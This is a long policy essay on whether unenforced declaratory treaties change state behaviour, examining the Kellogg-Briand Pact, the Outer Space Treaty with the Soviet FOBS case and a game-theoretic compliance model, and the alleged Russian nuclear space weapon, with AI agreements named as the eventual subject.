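# Do unenforced declaratory treaties change state behaviour? The historical record and its lessons for AI agreements

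## What an unenforced declaratory agreement is

In a declaratory agreement, governments state a rule or an aim but provide for no routine inspection and set no penalty for breach. Governments have made such agreements about war, weapons in orbit, germ weapons and human rights, and since 2023 about artificial intelligence. Some are treaties and others are political statements. They are less demanding than agreements with inspectors because governments don't have to open laboratories or military bases to foreigners. But a government can also break an inconvenient promise without facing any consequence laid down in the text, and lawyers, historians and political scientists have long argued over whether such promises change what states do.

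Much of the evidence comes from four agreements. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states on both sides of the Cold War promised to respect one another's frontiers and their own citizens' rights.

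"Non-binding", "unverifiable" and "toothless" describe separate features, and an agreement can have any one of them without the others. Critics of agreements like these tend to use the words interchangeably.

### Binding, verified, enforced

An agreement is legally binding if the states that made it meant to create obligations under international law. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works on codifying that law, has been trying to define non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's definition of one as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants jointly intended, and the title is weak evidence of that, so a "memorandum of understanding" may still be a treaty. A clause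 explicitly disclaiming legal force is only "normally sufficient" to make an agreement non-binding, because other clauses may contradict it.

The Helsinki Final Act has an indirect disclaimer of this sort. It says it is "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires states to register their treaties. *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents* (Fastenrath, 1997) argues that the clause can hardly mean anything except that the signatories did not want a treaty. Aldo Moro, then prime minister of Italy, told the signing conference that the obligations had "no legal character" but rested on "political and moral responsibility". Such a promise is usually called politically binding. Governments make it in public and owe it to one another politically, but international law does not oblige them to keep it.

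In Fastenrath's account, the difference between a treaty and a political promise matters less than one might expect. A state can base a claim on a treaty in an international court, or answer a breach with a reprisal, an act that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the law first, but both are rare. Governments far more often respond with pressure that was lawful all along, and they can do that over a broken political promise too. Other scholars think that legal form matters more. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the political science, set out their argument that a state that violates a treaty shows contempt for law in general as well as for the particular rule, so its reputation suffers more. This argument holds only if people rank law above other promises. Survey experiments provide some evidence that they do, since respondents turned against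 a policy more often when told that it broke international law, but Simmons warned against inferring electoral pressure from survey answers.

Legal force is also not a guide to how precise a promise is. Under the legally binding Outer Space Treaty, states agree to report on their activities in space only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Under the Final Act, which has no legal force, states are to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, or as much notice as they can if they arrange the exercise less than 21 days ahead.

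Verification means agreed procedures for checking whether the parties keep their word. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divided it into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the data, and judging whether they comply. That judgement is often political, however good the data. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, was heavily verified. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles, bombers and launchers with their locations, and inspectors visited the deployment sites to check the declared numbers, including warhead counts. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable procedures.

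States can still watch for breaches of an unverified agreement with their own satellites, radars and other instruments, which arms controllers call national technical means. They can do this whether or not the treaty mentions it, but a treaty can add a promise not to interfere. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged that promise in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had no inspectors. The practical question about an unverified promise is therefore whether outsiders can see a breach with their own equipment, which is much easier for a missile silo than for a laboratory.

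Enforcement means consequences for breaking the agreement, whether the agreement sets them or others impose them. It is different from verification, though the two are easily confused. New START provided for inspections, but it referred compliance disputes to a joint commission and set no penalty. According to Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification*, when states detect a breach and nobody brings a charge, verification is reduced to "simple monitoring". The Kellogg-Briand Pact has no monitoring, but its preamble says that a signatory that resorts to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty". This is the closest the text comes to a penalty, and it doesn't specify who would decide on the denial or what it would involve.

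Simmons observed that most treaties lack strong external enforcement, so declaratory agreements are more unusual for lacking verification than for lacking enforcement. Their texts also leave other states free to respond to a breach, for instance by imposing trade sanctions or breaking the same rule in return. "Unenforced" therefore describes the text of an agreement, not what other governments do after a breach. In some cases, their response mattered most.

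### The four texts side by side

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Core promise | Legal status | Checking or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg-Briand Pact | Signed August 1928, in force July 1929 | 15 signatories; 46 parties when it took effect | Renounce war as an instrument of national policy; settle disputes only by peaceful means | Binding treaty | None |
| Outer Space Treaty | Signed January 1967, in force October 1967 | 118 | Place no nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | Binding treaty | Consultation over harmful interference; visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies; no inspection in orbit |
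| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed April 1972, in force March 1975 | 189 | Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological or toxin weapons | Binding treaty | Consultation; complaint to the UN Security Council; no routine inspection |
| Helsinki Final Act | Signed August 1975 | 35 | Ten principles, among them inviolable frontiers and respect for human rights; notice of large manoeuvres | Politically binding | Follow-up meetings to review implementation; observers at manoeuvres by invitation; no complaint procedure |

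The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the modern count of parties to that treaty, and the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* gives the modern count for the space treaty.

Three of the four are ordinary treaties that governments ratified, so they are more than statements of goodwill. Each has a different weakness, shown in the last column.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to inspect one another's stations, equipment and vehicles, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons also covers Earth orbit, where a weapon would be of most military use, but no party has a right to inspect satellites there. Such a right would have been hard to exercise anyway because, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the United States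 had no means of inspecting satellites when the treaty was adopted. A participant in an expert meeting described in GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) called the treaty "an arms control treaty without a verification regime".

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same culture can therefore be lawful in a vaccine programme and unlawful in a weapons programme, which makes violations hard to establish. A state that suspects another may call for consultations under Article V, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI and submit its evidence. The parties have promised to cooperate if the Council investigates, but it does not have to, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.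 Russia used both procedures in 2022 to make allegations against Ukraine and the United States. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) treated these allegations as part of a disinformation campaign. The consultation ended without agreement on whether they had merit, according to *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022). Without neutral fact-finding, accusers as well as violators can abuse a complaint procedure.

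The Final Act has the least legal force of the four but the most provision for follow-up. Its signatories scheduled a review meeting in Belgrade for 1977, and each promised to publish the full text at home. They also confirmed a right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. There was no way to make a government comply, and the organisation that grew out of the Act still has none (Bond, 2025, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*).

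### Compliance and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason. Effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without the agreement. Suppose ten coastal states sign a declaration not to send submarines into a certain gulf. Seven of them own no submarines. Two own some but stopped using the gulf years ago because it is too shallow. The tenth used to patrol there and stops after signing. All ten comply, but the declaration has changed the conduct of at most one state, and it has had no effect if the tenth was about to scrap its submarines anyway.

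A state can also breach an agreement that has changed its behaviour. If the tenth state had cut its patrols from twelve a year to three because its neighbours kept quoting the declaration at it, it would still be in breach, but the declaration would have had an effect. A record of compliance or violations therefore does not by itself prove whether an agreement worked.

States tend to sign agreements they already meant to follow, so signatories may behave better than non-signatories even if the agreement did nothing. This is known as the selection problem. Simmons found that almost every study of treaties has some version of this problem and judged the statistical remedies "highly imperfect".

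### How a bare promise might matter

A promise without inspectors or penalties could still change conduct in at least five ways. They can operate together, but they require different kinds of evidence.

- It can record restraint that already suits both sides. Political scientists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it and losing the other side's cooperation. Writing the rule down makes it clearer what would count as a breach, and so reduces the risk that either side abandons its restraint by mistake.
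- It can change what counts as lawful. Here the promise may fail to stop a violator and still alter what follows, for example if other states practise non-recognition, refusing to treat seized territory as lawfully acquired. The Kellogg-Briand Pact also served as a legal basis for prosecuting "crimes against peace" at Nuremberg and Tokyo, as World History Commons notes.
- It can give citizens and foreign governments a standard to cite. Bond credits the Final Act with this: dissidents and Western governments held communist regimes to the human rights language that those regimes had signed.
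- It can stigmatise a practice, so that officials come to see it as something a respectable state does not do. UNODA makes this claim for the Biological Weapons Convention, which it credits with a "strong norm" against such weapons. One would look for governments that deny having the weapon where they might once have boasted of it. Denial is also what a successful cheat would offer, which makes this route hard to test.
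- It can start a process that leads to stronger rules. Fastenrath described non-legal texts as norms "on trial", which governments try out before they commit themselves in a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty had such a forerunner, and its preamble recalls it: a UN General Assembly resolution of 1963 that called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

Sceptics reply to all five that the promise does nothing. On this view, a state's interests produce both its signature and its later conduct, and the text has no effect of its own. Simmons noted that realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, now tend to take this position rather than the older one that international law is irrelevant. It is a sensible starting assumption given the selection problem, and anyone who claims that an agreement worked has to show why interests alone would not have produced the same behaviour.

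A worse possibility is false assurance, where a state relaxes its guard because it trusts a promise that others are secretly breaking. If the sceptics are right, a declaratory agreement wastes little more than the diplomats' time. False assurance leaves the honest signatory less safe than it would have been with no agreement, because it has given up a weapon or neglected a defence while its rival has kept working. This danger is greatest where cheating is hardest to detect. Secure World Foundation raised a related worry about confidence-building measures in space, which are promises between states to share information in order to reduce suspicion. It warned that governments may become convinced that these measures improve security when they do not.

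## The Outer Space Treaty and promises that are cheap to keep

Game theorists have a standard model of self-enforcing promises, which uses a few quantities that historians can at least roughly estimate. The Outer Space Treaty is a good case to apply it to because declassified files show what American officials thought about most of those quantities at the time.

### A model of a repeated promise

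Suppose two governments promise each other not to build something, and each decides in every period (a year, say) whether to keep its promise. R is a government's benefit per period when both comply, T is its benefit in a period when it cheats undetected, and P is its benefit per period after cooperation collapses. Cheating is tempting if T is larger than R, and collapse hurts if P is smaller than R. The weight a government puts on the next period is d, so d = 0.9 means it values next year's benefit at nine-tenths of this year's. The chance per period that the other side catches a cheat is q.

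A government that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth

$$V_{\text{comply}} = R + dR + d^2R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-d}$$

A government that cheats collects T first, because discovery comes only at the end of the period. With probability q the other side has then caught it, and it gets P in every later period. With probability 1 − q nobody has noticed, and it can cheat again with the same prospects as before. So

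$$V_{\text{cheat}} = T + d\left[q\,\frac{P}{1-d} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{cheat}}\right]$$

and, solving for the value of cheating,

$$V_{\text{cheat}} = \frac{T + dqP/(1-d)}{1-d(1-q)}$$

Keeping the promise pays when the value of complying is at least as large as this. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves $dq(R-P) \ge (1-d)(T-R)$. The left side is the expected loss from getting caught and the right side is the gain from cheating, each weighted by how much the government cares about the future. The lowest q that satisfies the condition is the detection threshold:

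$$q^* = \frac{(1-d)(T-R)}{d(R-P)}$$

Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. Complying is worth 3/0.1 = 30. The threshold for the yearly chance of discovery is (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.11. If the chance is only 0.05, cheating is worth about 37.6 and the state does better by breaking its promise. If it is 0.2, cheating is worth about 24.3 and the state does better by keeping it. The threshold is low, since a state that cheated at those odds would take nine years on average to be caught.

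| Change from the example | Threshold q* |
|---|---|
| None (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9) | 0.11 |
| Cheating pays barely more than complying (T = 3.1) | 0.006 |
| Cheating pays far more (T = 9) | 0.33 |
| There is little cooperation left to lose (P = 2.5) | 0.44 |
| The government cares much less about the future (d = 0.6) | 0.67 |

If a state gains no more by cheating than by complying, the threshold is zero or below, and the promise holds even without monitoring. Scholars who compare many treaties suspect that a good share of them are this easy to keep. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme was the opposite case, because the temptation to cheat was strong and the chance of discovery was small.

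The model makes promises look stronger than they are in one respect, because it assumes that the other side always reacts to a breach it has caught and that the resulting collapse is permanent. In practice, catching a breach requires somebody to see the act and other governments to agree that it breaks the rule. For the Outer Space Treaty, getting that agreement proved harder than seeing the act.

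### How the ban lost its inspectors

American officials initially wanted a ban they could verify. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 to keep nuclear weapons out of space, he asked for "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, though Moscow routinely rejected intrusive inspection. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified files to trace how the United States dropped this demand. In 1962 President Kennedy had the American position reviewed by a secret committee from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, whose existence was then secret. Kennedy's instruction, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was to find a position that avoided "compromising highly classified programs". Inspectors who got close enough to a satellite to check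 for a warhead could also have seen any spy cameras on board.

The committee also doubted that inspection would work. Checks before launch might be feasible, but existing instruments would miss small warheads, and the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The members unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban, but he overruled them. In a July 1962 memo, he questioned whether the insistence on inspection "must be maintained on all subjects" and asked what the United States could detect with its own equipment.

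In the same month the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The blast damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and its radiation made large parts of near-Earth space hostile to spacecraft for five years. That autumn Kennedy approved his arms control agency's recommendations for a separate agreement on outer space, according to Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State*, though he wanted to hear from his officials before they took any proposal to the UN.

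The Soviets also worried about inspectors. In September 1963 Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of possible inspection requirements. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on any. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly proposed a joint declaration, and in October the UN General Assembly adopted the ban as Resolution 1884.

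Negotiators later carried its language into Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty*, in which states promise not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The inspection right in Article XII applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Under Article X, a state may ask to watch another's launches, but that state can refuse. According to FAS, the US Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 April 1967, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

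### Why neither side much wanted orbital bombs

In September 1962, a year before the UN resolution and more than four years before the treaty, US deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric said that either superpower could now put thermonuclear weapons in orbit, but that it was "just not rational military strategy for either side in the foreseeable future". A ban would therefore require little sacrifice. The White House had approved the speech, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons*.

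A bomb in low orbit passes near any one target only a few times a day, because Earth turns about 22 degrees beneath it during each 88-minute orbit. A missile in a silo is ready to launch whenever its owner decides. McNamara (1967), in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, added that a weapon circling Earth before an attack would be exposed to destruction and would give the victim extra warning.

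Bomb-carrying satellites did have supporters. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes the hope that enough of them could threaten every acre of the globe and so make war obsolete. But the United States never took them past the design stage. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had created for such negotiations, warned of a "grim game" in which satellite bombers would lead to platforms to control them, weapons to destroy the platforms, and countermeasures to those weapons.

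In the model's terms, T (the payoff from cheating alone) was close to R (the payoff from mutual restraint) and may have been below it, while P, a competition in orbital weapons, was clearly worse. If T in the example above is 3.1 instead of 5, a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of discovery is enough to sustain the promise. So when Kennedy gave up inspection, it was hardly necessary to sustain the ban.

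### What the United States could see

In March 1967, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had to intensify its efforts to develop "capabilities to detect and verify the orbiting of nuclear weapons" and had to be able to deal with the threat "with or without a treaty". *The Orbital Bombing System*, an entry in the Congressional Record from that November, quotes his testimony. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously a month after he testified, so senators accepted the ban knowing that the country's most senior officer thought its monitoring inadequate.

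The Pentagon had put more effort into destroying satellites than into examining them. Porteous describes two programmes for nuclear-armed interceptors. Program 505 could reach satellites below 200 nautical miles and needed five hours to respond. Program 437 needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Another programme, Program 922, was meant to inspect satellites at close range, and its planners considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material. It lost its funding as the Vietnam War changed budget priorities, and it never flew.

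McNamara sounded more confident in November 1967. When a reporter suggested that the Soviet Union might put warheads into full orbit, he answered, "Maybe they will violate and if they will we will observe it." Asked how anyone would tell a bomb from an ordinary satellite, he did not explain, but argued that one bomb in orbit was "of no value" to Moscow. An attack on the roughly 40 bases that American bombers used would take a very substantial number of warheads, he said, and the Soviet Union was clearly not going to put that many into orbit.

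This argument is better than it first appears, because a single hidden bomb, though hard to detect, gained its owner almost nothing. A fleet large enough to matter would have required a burst of unexplained launches, which radar could detect. One of Kennedy's advisers had similarly said that a few hundred new objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. The United States could therefore tolerate being poor at detecting small breaches, as long as only large ones were worth committing. The argument fails for any weapon that is useful in small numbers.

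### The fractional orbital bombardment system

On 3 November 1967, 24 days after the treaty entered into force, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a weapon that would reach its target by way of orbit. American officials called it a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

An ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles above Earth. A FOBS rocket instead put its payload into a low orbit, about 100 miles up. Before the payload completed its first circuit, a braking rocket fired to drop it onto its target. Some of the flight paths passed below the view of the American early-warning radars, and the weapon could also approach from the south, which those radars did not cover. The flight could be as much as ten minutes shorter than an ICBM's. Nobody could work out where the warhead would land until the braking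 rocket fired, about three minutes and 500 miles from the target.

The design reduced both accuracy and payload. McNamara estimated the warhead at one to three megatons, a fraction of what the same rocket could carry as an ICBM, and said the weapon would never be accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. He thought it was probably meant to hit bombers by surprise before they could take off. The United States had examined such a weapon some years earlier and rejected it.

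American trackers saw the tests clearly. Time's *The Space Bomb* (1967) counted eleven launches since 17 September 1966, so the flights began before the treaty opened for signature and continued through its ratification. According to a memo in LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025), a file of declassified White House papers, the rockets headed due east from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, flew between 73 and 115 nautical miles up, and would have taken 87.8 minutes to complete an orbit. The payload came down just short of a full orbit, at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia.

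The purpose of the tests was much less clear. That memo, dated 17 October 1967, concluded that the Soviet Union was most probably practising bringing spacecraft back from the Moon. Two and a half weeks later, McNamara thought a weapon was more likely but said it was still "too early to be absolutely sure".

White House staff also disagreed about how useful the weapon was. In August 1967 the United States could not detect a FOBS attack, according to the archive's summary of a State Department intelligence note, *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (Hughes 1967). By November it was deploying a new kind of radar that could detect missiles beyond the horizon. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff reported that the radar had detected 105 of 109 launches, and he saw little point in FOBS. His colleague Robert Ginsburgh replied that at night it had detected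 only 13 of 18 launches of the most comparable missile. He worried that the Soviet Union could fire a FOBS every two minutes to pin American missiles in their silos until slower weapons arrived. He concluded that a Soviet decision to build FOBS "was not militarily irrational".

#### Why Washington called it lawful

That November, the State Department set out its legal position in a cable to every US diplomatic post. The treaty prohibits carrying nuclear weapons in orbit, and nobody had any evidence that the test vehicles carried one. The treaty does not prohibit developing such a system, testing it without a warhead or keeping it ready on the ground. The department also argued that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would land before completing an orbit.

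E. C. Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a White House body for space policy, accepted that a vehicle without a warhead broke no rule, but he rejected the argument about orbits. He pointed out that Article IV doesn't mention a "full orbit". A spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it is brought down early.

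Welsh was right about the physics. Keeny replied that the article was meant to stop governments from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail. Its drafters had deliberately left out delivery systems such as ICBMs, which also pass through space, and he saw FOBS as an extension of the ICBM. Keeny was less comfortable with the distinction McNamara had drawn in public. The Soviet rocket could clearly make several orbits, and by stressing that a fraction of an orbit was lawful, McNamara had implied that a system that made several orbits would violate the treaty even without a warhead. Keeny admitted that officials had not thought through what they would do if Moscow flew such a system, and recommended playing the point down.

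A West German foreign ministry official wondered why Washington had volunteered this defence of a Soviet weapon, according to a cable from the US embassy in Bonn. The papers suggest two reasons. In a statement he drafted for a senator, Keeny warned that hasty and unproven charges would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world". The State Department also wanted to preserve American freedom of action. In its cable, the department told diplomats that the United States had no plans for a FOBS of its own but would not feel constrained by the treaty if that changed.

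The United States watched the tests from the start and then decided that they did not violate the treaty. Better monitoring would have made no difference, because the disagreement was over what "place in orbit" meant.

#### Deployment and SALT II

The Soviet Union first deployed the missile on 19 November 1968 and put a regiment on alert on 25 August 1969, according to FAS. That regiment, with 18 launchers, was the only one equipped with the missile, according to Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile*. The missile stayed on alert for more than 13 years while the treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

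The 1967 papers fit poorly with the account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* that Moscow coined the word "fractional" so it could claim to be complying with the letter of the treaty. McNamara introduced FOBS as what "we call" the system, and American officials worked out the legal defence among themselves, though Moscow may well have been glad to use it.

The two governments explicitly banned the weapon in SALT II, the strategic arms treaty they signed in 1979, and the Soviet Union took its last fractional orbital missiles off duty in January 1983. FAS and Missilery.info both attribute the withdrawal to SALT II. If they are right, the Soviet Union would have complied with a treaty that the United States never ratified and that never entered into force. The archive's summary of the Hughes note gives a different explanation. From about 1970 American satellites could detect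 missile launches by their heat, which removed most of the surprise that FOBS was meant to achieve, and the Soviet Union retired the missiles once it recognised this. Giving up an obsolete weapon would have been little sacrifice. However, the satellites do not explain the timing of the withdrawal, which was probably due to SALT II, because they had been working for more than a decade by 1983.

SALT II was also easier to verify on this point than the Outer Space Treaty, because satellites could count silos, but in 1967 no instrument could detect whether a passing spacecraft carried a bomb.

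### What the treaty left open

The treaty allows a state to send a nuclear warhead through space on a ballistic missile and to put conventional weapons in orbit. Article IV bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it forbids military bases and the testing of "any type of weapons" on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Its drafters could have written the same about orbit. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that some analysts read the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space, but Article IV's wording counts against that reading.

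The Soviet Union used this freedom. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) lists a ground-controlled satellite interceptor, a more manoeuvrable successor named Naryad, and Skif/Polyus, a project for an orbital laser platform. The American interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads, but they were also compatible with the treaty because they were based on the ground. *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by October 2026 some states had deployed space weapons and experts wanted the treaty updated.

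The superpowers therefore kept a promise that required them to give up little. Neither is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty took effect, but they had made no promise about the kinds of space weapons they considered militarily useful.

### Recorded preferences or prevented hedging

On one reading of this record, the treaty changed nothing. Gilpatric had renounced orbital bombs in 1962, and the United States had no programme to give up. When the Soviet Union found a use for a weapon that travelled through orbit, it built one. McNamara's reasons for not copying it were accuracy, payload and the new radars, not the treaty.

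On the other reading, the treaty mattered because it gave each side a reason to think that the other was still abstaining. American restraint was conditional. A 1963 policy paper, published in the State Department's historical series, committed the United States to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit "so long as the USSR refrains", and recommended seeking a tacit or negotiated agreement to the same effect. A government with such a policy does not want orbital bombs for their own sake, but may build some as a hedge if it comes to believe that its rival is doing so. Gilpatric saw the same danger on the Soviet side. He could think of "no greater stimulus" for a Soviet effort than an American one, according to a passage of his speech quoted in an official National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) document.

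Such a hedge was most likely in November 1967. Two days after McNamara's announcement, Wilson (1967) reported in the Washington Post article *Calls for U.S. Counter-Weapon Intensify* that the new rocket was creating demand for an American answer. Because of the treaty, officials could reply that Moscow had not crossed an agreed line. McNamara also counted the breach of an agreement among the reasons the Soviet Union was unlikely to let its weapon circle Earth before attacking, so he at least thought the promise gave Moscow some further reason not to.

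There isn't much evidence beyond that. The United States hedged anyway, with interceptors and radars, and explicitly kept its right to build a FOBS. Conditional restraint also predates the treaty, and most of the reassurance could have come from the 1963 resolution or from Gilpatric's speech. The first reading explains most of what happened. The second plausibly adds a little, since the agreement probably made an unwanted race slightly less likely by settling what would count as starting one. Both governments had such weak reasons to build the weapon that it is hard to argue for a larger effect.

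### The alleged Russian weapon

Those reasons may have changed. In 2024 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which President Putin denied. The US Defense Intelligence Agency published the same assessment that year, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) notes. The agency repeated it in a November 2026 report. Such a weapon could cause the sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites, according to a passage quoted in David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026).

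On 23 November 2026, three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch the satellite Sputnik-S before the end of the year. Lewis (2026) examined these reports in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*. The satellite had stood fully built near Moscow for several years. Warnings from early November, which some NATO states had since shared, were that Russia could launch it within 60 days. But the German stories variously described Russia as able to launch, intending to launch and apparently planning to launch, so Lewis could not tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was or how confident they were. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, an earlier satellite for testing the effects of radiation.

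The Kremlin dismissed the reports on the day they appeared (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said that Russia "strictly adheres" to the Outer Space Treaty (Cotterell, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, 2026). Some independent experts also doubt the reports. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said he did not think there was evidence of Russia "putting anything nuclear in orbit" (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026).

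If the German reports are right, Russia has probably not yet broken the treaty. Porteous describes Sullivan as claiming that Russia is developing a weapon in violation of it, but under the reading the State Department gave its diplomats in 1967, a government may develop an orbital weapon, test it without a warhead and store it on the ground. Russia would break the treaty only when it launched the weapon into orbit with a warhead. If the satellite stayed in orbit, Russia could not argue, as it could with a FOBS, that the weapon had completed only a fraction of an orbit.

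Almost every term of the model is less favourable to the promise now than in the 1960s. McNamara could say that one bomb in orbit was useless because he was thinking of targets on the ground, but one may be enough against satellites. Porteous cites a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency finding that a single low-yield explosion at high altitude could, within weeks to months, disable every satellite in low orbit that lacks special protection against radiation. There were 24 satellites at risk in 1962, and Cotterell puts the number working today at about 15,800. Russia would lose satellites too, but it might judge that its opponents depended on theirs more, which would raise T. After years of sanctions and war in Ukraine, it may also have less cooperation to lose, which would bring P closer to R. Changing the earlier example to T = 7 and P = 2.5 raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.89. These values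 are only illustrative, but they show how a promise that held with almost no monitoring in 1967 could now fail even with good monitoring.

Western intelligence services seem to have noticed the programme years before any launch, but they have not been able to get other governments to act on it. In 2024 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution from the United States and Japan that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV, and it could also veto a response to the new allegation. Three think tanks, including Secure World Foundation, have convened experts to work out how states might check a suspicious satellite. In a November 2026 report, which Cotterell summarises, they judged verification "feasible". Their options include joint trials of methods for detecting a warhead in orbit, agreed rules for handling disputed evidence, and invitations to inspect a satellite before launch. The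 United States, Russia and China had just agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, where they could discuss such proposals.

By the end of November 2026, no nuclear weapon was known to have been placed in orbit. The 60 days, counted from the early November warnings, end in early January 2027.

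## The Kellogg-Briand Pact and the change in what counts as lawful

The governments that signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in 1928 promised to stop going to war, which meant giving up far more than the superpowers did when they kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. Every major power that fought in the Second World War had made this promise. The diplomat George Kennan called the Pact "childish, just childish", as Glennon (2017) recalls in *How Not to End War*. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, disagreed in their 2017 book *The Internationalists*. They conceded that the Pact did not stop wars from starting, but argued that it changed what a state could lawfully gain by winning one, and that this eventually made conquest rare.

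### The text and its exceptions

The Pact grew out of an American campaign to "outlaw" war, started in 1918 by Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer. James Shotwell, a historian at Columbia University, suggested to the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, that France make a treaty with the United States. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, widened the proposal to all states. Shotwell wanted law backed by the threat of force, but Levinson thought force would defeat the purpose, as Stephen Wertheim points out in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a debate among historians and political scientists about the book. The Pact's text follows Levinson on this point.

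The *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* has only two operative articles. In Article I the parties renounce war, and in Article II they promise to settle disputes peacefully. Neither article mentions conquest, territory or self-defence.

Kellogg dealt with self-defence outside the treaty text, telling the American Society of International Law in April 1928 that nothing in his draft restricted it because every sovereign state had that right inherently. Borchard (1929), a contemporary critic, listed the other exceptions that Kellogg accepted after French pressure. These were wars under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the Locarno treaties of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, and some unspecified "neutrality" treaties. Kellogg also assured the Senate that the United States could still enforce the Monroe Doctrine, its claim to keep European powers out of the Americas. Britain reserved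 its freedom of action in regions it considered vital to its security. Takó notes that scholars still disagree over whether these statements were reservations, which alter a state's obligations, or declarations of how a state interpreted them.

The self-defence exceptions left a large gap in the pact, whatever their legal status. Britain agreed with Kellogg that each state alone could decide when self-defence required war, so a government could start almost any war without admitting a breach. By June 1928 the English jurist Frederick Pollock had asked whether Kellogg had considered that implied exceptions might turn out wider than written ones, according to Papers Past's *Anti-War Pact*, a newspaper report of the time. Japan later relied on Kellogg's assurances in China, and Hitler claimed self-defence when he attacked Poland.

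The exceptions probably also made the Pact easier to join. Eventually 63 states did so, when only about 73 existed.

### From outlawed war to unrecognised conquest

Before 1928, as Hathaway and Shapiro describe the law, a state that claimed to have suffered a wrong could lawfully go to war over it. If it won, it became the lawful owner of the land it took, even if its complaint was flimsy. They argue that the Pact removed the basis of this rule by making such wars unlawful, so winning one no longer gave a state title to the land. An army could still occupy a city, but the city would legally remain part of the country that lost it.

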